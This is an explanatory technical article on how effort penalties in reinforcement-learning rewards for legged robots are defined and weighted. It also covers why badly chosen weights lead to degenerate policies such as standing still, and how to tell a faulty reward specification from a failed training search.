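# Effort penalties in reinforcement learning and the degenerate policies they produce

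## How a penalty on effort enters the reward

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a controller by trial and error. A designer writes a formula that scores the machine's behavior, and a training program adjusts the controller until it scores highly. Engineers use the method for legged robots, robot arms, drones and simulated bodies. The formula rewards the task itself, such as walking at a given speed, and usually subtracts a penalty for effort, which can mean large motor commands, energy use or abrupt movement. There are sound engineering reasons for the penalty, but it can also produce a controller that scores well while barely moving.

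### Policy, episode, reward and return

A four-legged robot can be trained to walk forward at 1 m/s by learning a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for the A1, a commercial four-legged robot. Their policy is a small neural network that takes in its own previous action and 30 numbers (the angles and speeds of twelve joints, the roll and pitch of the trunk, and which of the four feet touch the ground). It outputs twelve target joint angles. A PD controller, which acts like a spring with a damper, converts each target angle into a torque, the turning force the motor applies at the joint.

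An episode is one attempt at the task. The robot starts from some pose, acts for many short steps, and stops when it falls or when the time runs out. At every step the designer's formula yields one number, the reward. The return is the sum of those rewards over the episode, usually with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 gives distant rewards nearly full weight. Training maximises the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. The best policy can therefore include a step that loses reward, if later steps make up for the loss.

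Policy-gradient training runs the current policy many times with random noise in its actions and records the return that followed each action. It then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions with better returns than expected become more likely and the others less likely. As Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, the procedure needs no equations of motion, only samples of what happened. Fu and colleagues used 1.5 billion samples, about a day of computation on a desktop machine with one graphics processor. All of the samples come from the current policy plus noise, so a gait that never appears in them contributes nothing to the update.

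### The weighted sum

The standard way to charge for effort is to subtract it:

r = r_task − λ·c

Here r is the reward for one step. The task reward r_task is for doing the task, which in the example is moving at close to 1 m/s. The term c measures the effort in that step, which designers can define as torque, power, the size of the action or one of several other quantities. The penalty weight λ sets how much task reward one unit of effort cancels.

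The reward that Fu and colleagues used has this form, and their rules for setting its constants extend to a target speed of 1 m/s. At that target, the robot receives 20 points for each step on which it is still upright (a survival bonus, which can count as part of the task reward) and loses 20 points for each m/s of error in its speed. It loses slightly more if it drifts sideways or turns. The cost c is mechanical power, calculated as torque multiplied by joint speed and summed over the twelve motors, and λ is 0.04. If the robot moves straight ahead at 0.9 m/s while its motors deliver 40 watts, the step earns 20 − 2 − 1.6 = 16.4 points. If λ were ten times as large, the same step would earn 2 points.

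*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) writes the sum differently, as r = (1 − w)·r_base + w·r_aux, where r_base holds the terms that help with the task and r_aux the terms that describe how the robot should behave while doing it. If r_aux is −c, dividing by (1 − w) gives the standard form, r_base − λc, with λ = w/(1 − w). Dividing every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy scores best. Weights w of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to λ = 1/3, 1 and 3.

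In either notation the return is a single number, so a point saved on effort counts exactly as much as a point earned by walking. The designer can give the task priority over saving effort only through the size of λ. Freitag and colleagues say that too high a weight discourages the exploration the robot needs to learn the task, while too low a weight leaves the behaviour terms without effect.

Effort penalties are built into some of the simulated tasks that researchers use to compare training algorithms. The best known are Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid, in which a simulated body has to move forward. In the PyBullet versions, according to *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020), the reward combines forward velocity and a survival bonus, then subtracts a control cost and penalties for needless collisions and for pushing joints towards their limits. In Reacher,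 a two-segment arm has to touch a target, and the reward combines the distance to the target with what Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, calls a small control cost. Other suites leave effort out, so researchers who care about it add their own penalties. Freitag and colleagues added a penalty on acceleration to twelve tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and penalties on effort and jerk to four robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill3.

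### Why designers charge for effort

A reward for speed alone does not determine how a robot should move. It can reach 1 m/s by walking, trotting, hopping or scrabbling, and all of these earn the same task reward if they hold the speed equally well, even though some can use much more energy than others. In simulation, at a target of 0.375 m/s, the policy that Fu and colleagues trained with an energy penalty used 30.7 units of energy per metre, while a conventional model-based controller walking at nearly the same speed used 87.0. At 1.5 m/s the difference was small, 90.7 against 93.9. An effort penalty gives a higher total reward to whichever of two equally good ways of holding the speed takes less effort, so the designer may not need to prescribe a gait. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024)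 reports that a single energy term was enough for a quadruped to walk at low speeds and trot at higher ones.

A penalty on abrupt action also helps protect hardware. Policies trained without one tend to jitter, sending commands that swing back and forth many times a second. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, found that trained policies flipped between extreme actions even in a noiseless one-dimensional toy problem, where the optimal action is to close the gap to a target. On a real quadrotor drone, this jitter overheated the motors and shortened the flights. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, also lists needless joint acceleration, actuator load and mechanical wear among the problems.

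It is uncertain how far a penalty in the reward reduces jitter. Mysore and colleagues cut the drone's power consumption by almost 80% with a smoothness term applied directly to the policy network during training, rather than through the reward. The controller they improved on still jittered, even though its designers had tuned its reward for smoothness. *Athena-WBC* (2026) reports better results for reward penalties on a humanoid robot. High frequencies made up 0.063 of the variation in the robot's actions without any smoothness terms, and 0.009 with smoothness penalties in the reward. However, such penalties can limit how closely the robot tracks the motion it should follow.

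Jitter matters most when a policy leaves the simulator. Designers usually train a policy in simulation, where falls do no damage, and then run it on a physical robot, a step known as sim-to-real transfer. A simulated motor may deliver any torque instantly, but a real one responds with a delay and has less torque available as it turns faster, so it cannot produce the rapid reversals that a jittery policy depends on. *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (2020) adds that high-frequency inputs can trigger behaviour in a machine that is difficult to model, and that engineers who design controllers from models have long penalized control inputs for this reason.

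### Degenerate policies

A degenerate policy is one that scores well, or that training settles on, while failing to do what the designer wanted. Four kinds come up repeatedly where effort carries a price:

- **Freezing.** The robot moves little or not at all. Freitag and colleagues give saving energy by staying put as their standard example of a policy that meets one objective and neglects the rest.
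- **Ending the episode early.** If most steps lose points, a short episode loses fewer. Irpan passes on a colleague's story of an agent that should have crossed a room, where leaving the permitted area ended the episode without a fine. Positive reward was hard to reach and negative reward plentiful, and the trained agent left the area as quickly as it could. The story does not involve effort, but an effort penalty is a steady source of negative reward.
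- **Odd low-effort gaits.** The robot covers the ground, and does it by dragging a leg or shuffling in a way that no engineer would put on a real machine.
- **Use of simulator errors.** The robot exploits motion that the simulated physics allows and real physics does not. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, show a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. An effort penalty raises the relative score of any movement that the simulator gives away free.

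### Faults of specification and faults of search

A trained robot can stand still because of a fault in the reward specification or a fault in the search, and its behavior alone doesn't show which. If standing still earns the highest return the written reward allows, the specification is at fault, and even a perfect training algorithm would produce the same behavior. The search is at fault if a walking policy exists that earns a higher return under the same reward, penalty included, but training failed to find it.

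The cleanest demonstration comes from a teaching exercise with no robot in it. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, used a grid of five squares by five, small enough to compute the best possible policy exactly. The agent starts in one corner and can reach a goal worth 10 points in the opposite corner in eight moves. Each earlier move costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. There are also pits, four moves from the start, which end the episode. They normally cost 10 points, but suppose a student changes the pit's value to +5. The two routes are then worth:

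- goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38
- pit: 5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.00

With the pit at +5, the goal is clearly better, yet the agent headed for the pit in all ten training runs. The pit is nearer, and falling in ends the episode before the agent can discover what lies further on. With the pit at +20, the agent again heads for it in all ten runs, but this is now the right choice because the pit route is worth 16.86. The best policy switches from goal to pit at a pit value of 7.774. Heading for the pit is a search failure below that value and a specification failure above it, but watching the agent doesn't reveal which failure has occurred. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as an agent exploiting a bad reward.

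The literature's terms for these failures are of limited help, partly because "reward hacking" is used loosely. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose, and they attribute it to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses "reward hacking" for the gaming of a misspecified reward, whereas Freitag and colleagues use it for a robot stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a quite different one scores higher. Irpan treats these as separate problems, and in his experience reward hacking "is the exception" and a poor local optimum is the common case. His example is a HalfCheetah that learned to travel on its back. He guesses that it first found falling forward better than standing, then found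 that a backflip earned slightly more, and by then could more easily learn to push itself along upside down than to get up and run.

Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task's specification, and under that broad definition simulator errors are specification errors. The sliding walker may really have had the better score inside the faulty simulator. The repair, however, belongs in the simulator's physics, and rewriting the reward may only move the problem.

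More and better training may carry a robot out of a local optimum, but it tends to make matters worse when the reward is misspecified. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found this in a traffic simulation. Smaller policy networks let a car merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car because that scored better on the written reward. The outcome the designers cared about then fell sharply. Fixing a misspecified reward means changing it, perhaps by using a smaller λ or another measure of effort. If the fault is in the search, the designer can keep the reward but has to change how training reaches the good policy, for instance by bringing the penalty in late.

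Jueng computed the best policy for 25 squares, but nobody can do this for a walking robot, because its joint angles and torques vary continuously. The designer can instead take any policy that walks, perhaps one trained with the penalty switched off, and score it under the full reward. If it scores higher than the frozen policy, this proves that the search failed to find a better policy. If it scores lower, the search may still be at fault, because a more economical gait that nobody has found might score higher.

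## What each kind of effort penalty measures

Two definitions of the effort term c in r_task − λ·c can rank the same two movements in opposite orders. A robot standing motionless on bent knees incurs no penalty if c measures mechanical power, but a substantial one if c measures torque. Whether a policy that stands still scores higher than one that walks therefore depends on the definition of c as well as on λ.

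### Squared action

The simplest cost is the sum of the squares of the policy's outputs:

c = a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²

A penalty on squared action needs no model of the motors, but its physical meaning depends on what the policy's outputs control. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite in which each action is a motor torque. Squared action is then a form of squared torque, so the penalty is lowest when the body goes limp.

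Policies for real walking robots usually output target angles instead, measured from a nominal pose such as an ordinary stance. For the Solo12, a light open-source quadruped, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute the torque at each joint in two steps:

q_target = q_nominal + 0.3·a

τ = Kp·(q_target − q) − Kd·ω

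Here q is the joint's measured angle, ω is its speed, and Kp and Kd are the PD controller's stiffness and damping. Fu and colleagues also add the network's output to the standing robot's joint angles. In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024) state that a zero action corresponds to the nominal joint position.

A zero action in such a system commands the nominal pose, whatever torque that requires. Mahankali and colleagues set Kp to 20 Nm per radian. With that stiffness and a zero action, a knee that sags 0.5 radians under the robot's weight receives 10 Nm of torque, but the action penalty is 0. If the leg instead hangs free, 0.5 radians from the nominal pose, and its target is set to the same angle, the motor applies no torque, yet the squared action is 0.25 (with the action in radians). The penalty therefore measures deviation from the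 nominal pose rather than effort, and a robot that must swing its legs to walk cannot avoid being penalized.

The action also does not indicate where the leg actually is. On the real Solo12, the joints did not reach their target angles, and Aractingi and colleagues compare the targets to the far ends of elastic strings that pull on the joints. They penalize posture with a separate term, the squared distance between the measured and nominal joint angles.

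### Absolute and squared torque

A torque penalty sums either |τ| or τ² over the joints. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current in its windings, and the heat in those windings grows with the square of the current. If the motors are alike, the sum of absolute torques therefore tracks total winding current, and the sum of squares tracks total heat. The squared form also penalizes the same total torque more when fewer joints carry it. One joint carrying 10 Nm gets a penalty of 100, while two joints carrying 5 Nm each get 50 in total, although the absolute sum is 10 in both cases.

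Peri and colleagues use the absolute sum because they want to conserve battery life. They argue that a simulator does not report current, but torque is proportional to it, and that mechanical power underestimates current when a joint pushes hard while barely moving. This is right for the current in the motor windings, but current at the battery follows total electrical power, which includes the work of moving the joint. A stalled motor needs only a small voltage to keep a large current flowing, and the motor controller steps the battery's voltage down to provide it, so the battery supplies less current than the windings carry.

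Their measurements on a Go2, a commercial quadruped, fit this reading. When the robot walked at 0.5 m/s, one policy applied 16% less torque than the other and drew 20% less battery current. But when the robot went from standing to walking under its factory controller, torque rose by only 15% while current rose by 60%. So torque seems to rank policies reasonably well within one task but to miss much of the difference in current between tasks.

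A torque penalty favours behaviours that reduce leverage. A body's weight exerts less torque on the knee when the leg is nearly straight, and one of Peri and colleagues' policies learned to stand as tall as it could. The penalty doesn't directly count joint speed, so rapid, light movements can also incur little penalty. Peri and colleagues also point out that an unweighted sum ignores differences between motors and gear ratios, though a designer who knows these differences can correct for them with a coefficient for each joint.

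### Signed and absolute mechanical power

Mechanical power, τ·ω, is zero for a joint that holds 10 Nm without moving, although the squared torque is 100.

Braking is harder to deal with because it makes the product of torque and velocity negative. If one joint drives at +10 W while another brakes at −10 W, signed power adds the two and gives 0 W, which would suit a motor that returned all its braking energy to the battery. Counting only the positive part gives 10 W, which would suit a motor that wasted its braking energy but drew no extra power to brake. Absolute power gives 20 W, which treats braking as though it used as much energy as driving.

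Fu and colleagues use the signed sum, written as −τᵀq̇, where q̇ is the vector of joint speeds. Over a full stride at steady speed on level ground, the body ends with the energy it began with. The motors' net work then equals the energy lost to impacts, slipping feet and friction, so signed power measures mechanical waste. A leg that absorbs 10 joules on landing and delivers 10 joules at push-off incurs no penalty, as if its motor were a perfect spring. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's actual energy consumption depends on its hardware and that they could not measure it directly.

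Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, changed the signed sum to an absolute one. A negative penalty adds to the reward, and they wanted to stop the policy from earning positive reward from errors in the simulated contacts. However, their printed formula takes the absolute value of the whole dot product of torque and joint speed. This prevents a negative total, but the joints are still summed first, so +10 W at one joint and −10 W at another cancel to 0.

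To penalize each joint's braking separately, the formula has to take the absolute value of each joint's power before summing. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) does this for a legged robot with an arm, then turns the total, P, into a reward, exp(−P/μ), instead of subtracting it. The legs and the arm have separate terms, and in each, μ is half the nominal peak power of the motors involved. Such a term can never make a step's reward negative, but it is still largest when P is zero, as it is when the joints are motionless. It is also steepest there, so the first watt above zero lowers the reward about 2.7 times as much as an additional watt at P = μ.

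Torque and power often fall together. Fu and colleagues penalized only signed work, yet torque, changes in torque, joint speed, foot slip and action size all declined during training. But *PhySA* (2026), which concerns smoother motion for simulated humanoids, reports a case where power fell and torque rose. Over eight paired runs, the smoother controller used 43% less mechanical power than the baseline (569 W against 1,000 W) but 6% more torque, with its joints moving 35% more slowly. A power penalty would strongly favour the smoother controller, while a torque penalty would mildly favour the baseline.

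### Positive power and heat

A motor that holds a weight still does no mechanical work, but its windings get hot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions*, derive a cost that includes this heat from a standard model of a direct-current motor:

1. The torque is proportional to the current, τ = k·i, so the current is τ/k.
2. The voltage has to overcome both the voltage that the turning motor generates, k·ω, and the winding resistance r. It is therefore k·ω + r·τ/k.
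3. Electrical power is voltage times current, which comes to τ·ω + (r/k²)·τ².

The first term in that result is mechanical power and the second is heat. To find r/k² for the A1, Yang and colleagues read one point off the manufacturer's performance curve. At a motor torque of 4 Nm the motor delivers about 400 W at roughly 50% efficiency, so about another 400 W must go into heat, and r/k² is 400/16 = 25. The gears multiply the torque by 9.1 between motor and joint, which makes the coefficient 25/9.1², or about 0.3, for torque measured at the joint. The cost is then

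c = Σ max(τ·ω + 0.3·τ², 0)

The penalty for a joint that holds 10 Nm without moving is now 30 W. The penalty has a floor of zero because the robot's battery system cannot take energy back. The floor applies to each motor after the two terms are added, so braking energy can still offset heat within the same motor. For a joint that resists with 10 Nm while turning backwards at 1 rad/s, the penalty is −10 + 30 = 20 W, and above 3 rad/s it is zero.

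*Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) penalizes only positive mechanical power, on the grounds that motors in current quadrupeds dissipate braking energy rather than recover it. It leaves out winding heat and friction, so torque that holds a joint still is not penalized.

The table applies the formulas to two situations. In the first, one joint exerts 10 Nm of torque without moving. In the second, two joints each exert 10 Nm while moving at 1 rad/s, one driving and the other braking.

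| Cost | Used by | One joint holding still | Two joints, +10 W and −10 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ\|τ\| | Peri and colleagues | 10 | 20 |
| Στ² | common proxy | 100 | 200 |
| Στ·ω | Fu and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| \|Στ·ω\| | Agarwal and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Σ\|τ·ω\| | the lunar robot | 0 | 20 |
| Σmax(τ·ω, 0) | *Physical Imitation Learning* | 0 | 10 |
| Σmax(τ·ω + 0.3τ², 0) | Yang and colleagues | 30 | 60 |

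The numbers in different rows have different units and scales, so a weight λ that works with one formula means nothing for another.

Mahankali and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the battery consumption of a real Go1, another commercial quadruped. The formula adds a mechanical term, a heating term of 0.7·‖τ∗g‖² (where g stands for the gear ratios) and a constant 42 for the battery, then subtracts a survival bonus of 200. The total is multiplied by a negative coefficient, so a step earns a net bonus whenever the mechanical and heating terms sum to less than 158. The two constants do not affect which of two policies scores better if their episodes are equally long, but they matter when an episode can end early, which is why the team included the bonus.

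As printed, their mechanical term limits the torque to no less than −3 before multiplying by joint speed, whereas Yang and colleagues set a floor on the power. A negative torque can drive or brake a joint, depending on which way the joint is turning. At −10 Nm and −1 rad/s, the motor delivers 10 W, but the formula gives only 3 W. At +10 Nm and −1 rad/s, the motor brakes, and the formula subtracts the full 10 W.

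### The Solo12 power model

Aractingi and colleagues charge only for losses. For each of the Solo12's twelve joints, they compute a friction torque and then two kinds of lost power:

τ_f = 0.0477·sign(ω) + 0.000135·ω

P_friction = τ_f·ω

P_heat = (τ + τ_f)²/4.81

The constants come from earlier measurements of the robot's actuators. A joint that holds 1 Nm without moving loses 0.21 W. If it delivers the same torque at 10 rad/s, it loses about 0.72 W, most of it to friction. The penalty excludes the 10 W of mechanical power the joint delivers and any energy it absorbs when braking. The losses are never negative, so the policy cannot collect a bonus from this term.

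Aractingi and colleagues trained policies with different penalty weights and ran each for five simulated seconds at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s.

| Weight on power loss | Average power (W) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |
| Separate torque, speed and acceleration penalties | 15.5 | 0.122 |

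Raising the weight from 0 to 1 cut power by 23%, from 17.7 W to 13.7 W, while the speed error rose from 7.9% to 9.2%. (The published error percentages are relative to 1 m/s. Relative to the commanded 1.5 m/s, they would be 5.3% and 6.1%.) Raising the weight from 1 to 4 saved another 3.5 W but added four times as much error as the first increase. Aractingi and colleagues still consider weights of 3 to 4 attractive, and report that training fails above 10.

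The last row shows a policy trained with three conventional penalties instead of the power term. It used more power than the policy with a power weight of 1 and followed the command less closely. The policy with a power weight of 2 had the same speed error as the conventional one and used 3.5 W less. Aractingi and colleagues found it easier to tune one weight than three weights on quantities with different units.

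This is decent evidence for the combined formula, but the test scored power with the same model that one group of policies had trained on, which gave that group an advantage. The three-penalty policies also varied a good deal, and the table has only one row for them, so better values for the three weights might narrow the gap.

### Cost of transport

All the costs so far are charges per step, whether or not the robot gets anywhere. Cost of transport divides energy by weight times distance, or equivalently power by weight times speed:

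CoT = P/(m·g·v)

The cost of transport has no units, so it can be used to compare robots of different sizes. A 15 kg robot that uses 150 W at 1 m/s has a cost of transport of about 1.02.

The effect of a cost-of-transport penalty depends on which speed the formula uses. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates its gaits with the robot's actual average speed. By this measure, a robot that uses power while standing still has an infinite cost of transport, so freezing is the worst possible result. But as a training penalty, it could also push the robot away from its commanded speed. In the paper's tests, trotting had a cost of transport of 1.09 at 0.5 m/s and 0.98 at 1.0 m/s, so a robot told to trot at 0.5 m/s would lower its penalty by going twice as fast.

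Yang and colleagues divide power by the commanded speed in their training reward. The policy cannot change the commanded speed, so for any given command the penalty is power multiplied by a constant, and a robot that stands still is not penalized more for failing to cover ground. The division does change the effective penalty weight from one command to another. With their constants, each watt subtracts 0.0025 points at a command of 1 m/s and 0.0010 at 2.5 m/s. The lower weight at higher speeds allows more of the power that fast running needs. As the commanded speed approaches zero, the penalty per watt grows without limit, and their episodes begin with a command of zero, where the printed formula is undefined.

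### Action rate and jerk

Penalties on abrupt change measure how sharply actions change, not how much energy they use. The action-rate penalty is the squared difference between successive actions, (a_t − a_{t−1})². Aractingi and colleagues apply it to the target angles and add a second-order version, (a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2})², which penalizes changes in the rate of change.

If one target alternates between 0 and 0.1 radians and another climbs steadily from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, both change by 0.1 at every step, so the first-order penalty is 0.01 per step for each. The second-order penalty is 0.04 per step for the alternating target and zero for the steady climb. The second-order penalty therefore isolates jitter, while the first-order penalty also penalizes fast, smooth motion. Both penalties are zero for a target that never moves, even if the motor is exerting a large torque to hold the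 position.

These penalties also depend on how often the policy acts. If a designer doubles the control rate from 50 to 100 times a second, each step of the same smooth movement is half as large. The first-order penalty falls to a quarter of its value per step, or half per second, and the second-order penalty falls to an eighth per second. A difference in control rate alone can make a weight copied from one robot to another several times too weak or too strong.

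Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Agarwal and colleagues penalize something close to it, the change in force on each foot from one time step to the next, to limit backlash in the motors. The penalty is large for a hard landing and zero for a foot that stays on the ground under a constant load.

Smoother motion can save energy indirectly. *PhySA* treats mechanical power and total work as consequences of jerk, and attributes its energy saving to slower joints. However, penalizing action rate or jerk does not guarantee slower joints.

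### Power measured on the robot

*Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a study of sim-to-real transfer on several legged robots, sorts energy models by how much they include. The crudest use squared torque, the next add mechanical power and winding heat together, and the most detailed also compute losses in the motor's iron and magnets. The detailed models take a lot of computation, so the study proposes a simpler loss model, specific to the type of motor most of these robots use, that is fast enough for training.

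Nai, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, used predicted battery current as the effort penalty. The voltage was stable during a run, so current could stand in for power. Common simulators compute how bodies move but do not model the motor electronics or how a robot's electrical subsystems interact. The researchers therefore ran policies on a real Go1, recorded the battery current, and trained a neural network to predict it from the joint torques and speeds. They then added the network to the simulator to calculate the penalty.

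When the penalty is learned, a policy may find movements unlike those in the network's training data, for which the predicted penalty is too low. Nai and colleagues limited how far each new policy could depart from an earlier one, tested the best six policies on the robot, added the new recordings to the training data and repeated the cycle. Four rounds took 384,000 samples from the real robot.

For comparison they fine-tuned the same starting policy with the analytical formula that Yang and colleagues had derived, mechanical power plus heat with a floor at zero. They tested 24 of the resulting policies on the robot, as many as for their own method, and reported the largest saving. Each test alternated the old and new policies on the same robot every 80 seconds. These are the reductions in power after subtracting what the robot uses with its motors idle:

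| Speed (m/s) | Analytical formula | Learned from battery data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 28.4% |
| 0.8 | 6.2% | 27.0% |
| 1.1 | 5.0% | 24.2% |

With the idle consumption included, the learned penalty still saved about 20%, and the formula between 4% and 8%.

Among the policies that Nai and colleagues tried on the robot, a larger saving predicted by the formula tended to go with a smaller real one, and many policies that it predicted would save power used more. This is a strong reason to be cautious about energy savings reported from simulation alone. The formula may still be useful, because the tested policies were the ones it had ranked highest, and a correlation within such a narrow group can be weak or reversed even when the measure works over a wider range. The learned penalty was also corrected over four rounds of robot tests, so some of its lead may come from the repeated testing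 rather than from a better measure of power. The experiment covered one robot model on flat ground.

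## When doing nothing earns the highest reward

For a given measure of effort, the penalty weight λ determines whether moving is worthwhile. Mahankali and colleagues warn that if λ is too large, a policy can raise its total score by using very little energy and ignoring the task. Standing still then maximizes the reward as written, so a better training algorithm would only find that policy sooner.

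### The break-even weight

Take two policies whose episodes last equally long. The frozen one earns a task reward r₀ per step and spends effort c₀. The moving one earns r₁ and spends c₁. Freezing scores higher when

r₀ − λ·c₀ > r₁ − λ·c₁

which rearranges to

λ·(c₁ − c₀) > r₁ − r₀

So freezing earns more than moving when λ times the extra effort of moving exceeds the extra task reward. The two policies tie at the break-even weight, λ* = (r₁ − r₀)/(c₁ − c₀). If rewards vary during the episode, the same comparison holds with discounted sums instead of per-step values.

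An effort penalty discourages walking only by the amount that walking increases the penalty over standing still. A robot standing on bent knees already receives a torque penalty, so walking adds less to it. With a power penalty, the whole power of the gait counts against walking, because joints that aren't moving produce no mechanical power.

Under the reward that Fu and colleagues used, a robot with a target speed of v m/s loses 20·v points per step if it stands still and none if it moves at exactly the target speed, before the energy penalty. With λ = 0.04, standing still earns more only if the gait uses more than 500·v watts, or 500 joules per metre. Their gaits used between 30.7 and 90.7 units of energy per metre in simulation. If the unit is the joule, even the highest figure is less than a fifth of the break-even amount, so if a robot had stayed frozen under this reward, the search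 would have been at fault.

### Slow commands and the exponential tracking reward

Many designers of walking robots now reward speed tracking with an exponential:

r_task = exp(−(v − v_cmd)²/0.25)

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used this formula to train the four-legged robot ANYmal. *FT-WBC* (2026) uses the same form for a legged robot that also handles objects, but divides the squared error by 0.0625, so the reward falls faster. In both papers, the reward is 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and approaches 0 as the error grows.

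A robot that stands still when commanded to move at 1 m/s earns exp(−4), or 0.018. At a command of 0.5 m/s, it earns exp(−1), or 0.368. Moving can therefore add at most 0.982 per step at the faster command and 0.632 at the slower one.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Reward for standing still | Most that moving can add | Same, per m/s of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.779 | 0.221 | 0.88 |
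| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.98 |
| 2.0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

If every speed took the same extra effort, raising λ would make the robot ignore the slowest commands first. When the commanded speed is 0.1 m/s, a robot that stands still already gets 96% of the reward, so even a light penalty makes walking earn less than standing still. A designer who tests the policy only at full speed could miss this problem.

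Real effort grows with speed, which changes the order in which commands fail. The last column of the table assumes that the extra effort is proportional to speed, and shows the penalty per m/s above which freezing earns the highest reward. Very slow commands still fail first, but a command of 2 m/s now fails before one of 1 m/s, and the most robust command is about 0.56 m/s. But a legged robot has to lift and swing its legs even to creep, so the slowest gaits probably take more effort than this assumption implies, which would make slow commands more fragile than the column suggests.

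The change from walking to freezing can also be abrupt. When effort is proportional to speed and the command is 1 m/s, the best speed falls only to about 0.86 m/s as the penalty rises to 1.05 per m/s, then drops to zero just above that penalty. This threshold is a little higher than the 0.98 in the table because the robot can save effort by going slightly slower than commanded. A designer who raises λ in steps may see nearly normal walking at one setting and none at the next.

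Agarwal and colleagues instead reward forward speed with v_cmd − |v_cmd − v|, which gives a motionless robot zero at every command and an obedient one v_cmd. If effort is proportional to speed, obeying and standing still earn the same total reward when the effort penalty is 1 per m/s, whatever the command. Slow commands are therefore no more likely than fast ones to leave the robot standing still.

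Designers can set the effort penalty well below the break-even point. Rudin and colleagues give squared torque a weight of 0.00002 and tracking speed a weight of 1. For the torque penalty alone to make standing still earn more reward than walking at 1 m/s, walking would have to add about 49,000 to the sum of squared torques, equivalent to raising the torque at all twelve joints from 0 to 64 Nm. Their reward also penalizes joint motion, changes in the target angles and collisions, so the true margin is smaller.

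### Contrast with the linear-quadratic regulator

Control engineers have penalized effort for decades without producing machines that stay still. Their standard tool, the linear-quadratic regulator, controls systems with linear dynamics by minimizing the sum of squared errors plus ρ times the sum of squared control inputs. The weight ρ has the same role as λ.

In the simplest case the error is x, the controller adds u to it at each step, and the total cost is Σ(x² + ρ·u²). The best controller always applies u = −k·x, where

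P = (1 + √(1 + 4ρ))/2

k = P/(P + ρ)

The controller removes 62% of the error at each step when ρ = 1, 9.5% when ρ = 100, and about 1% when ρ = 10,000. The control shrinks roughly as 1/√ρ, but no finite penalty makes it zero.

The difference arises partly because the controller's error cost has no upper limit. An uncorrected error of 1 adds 1 to the total at every step, and an error of 10 adds 100. Under the exponential reward, a robot can never lose more than 1 per step, however far it is from the commanded speed. Once λ times the effort of moving exceeds 1 per step, no error is large enough to justify moving.

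Squaring the control penalty also matters because its slope is zero at zero control. A very small correction therefore adds almost no penalty but reduces the error in proportion to its size. A penalty of p·|u|, or p times speed for a robot, would instead rise at the full rate p from the first bit of movement. With a squared speed error and a penalty of p·v, the best speed is v_cmd − p/2, which reaches zero at p = 2·v_cmd even though the error penalty is unbounded.

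Squaring the effort term does not fix the exponential reward either. With a command of 1 m/s and a penalty of 2·v², the reward is highest at about 0.05 m/s, so the robot still barely moves.

### Experiments with different weights

Peri and colleagues varied the effort weight λ for a simulated dog with 38 motors, measuring effort as the sum of absolute torques. On the running task, weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar returns, although the torques differed. At 0.1 the return was low because the dog crawled instead of running. The same weight worked well for walking. For a simulated humanoid that had to sit, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 gave policies that performed equally well and used equally little effort.

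The break-even formula explains this pattern, since running takes more effort than walking and sitting takes little. It also explains why a weight rarely carries over from one design to another. Peri and colleagues tuned a weight by hand for a real Go2 quadruped, using a different task reward, and found that the best value was 0.0002, 500 times smaller than the weight that suited the walking dog.

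The sweep does not show that crawling was the best policy at λ = 0.1, because the policy that learned to run at λ = 0.01 might score higher than crawling even with the larger penalty weight.

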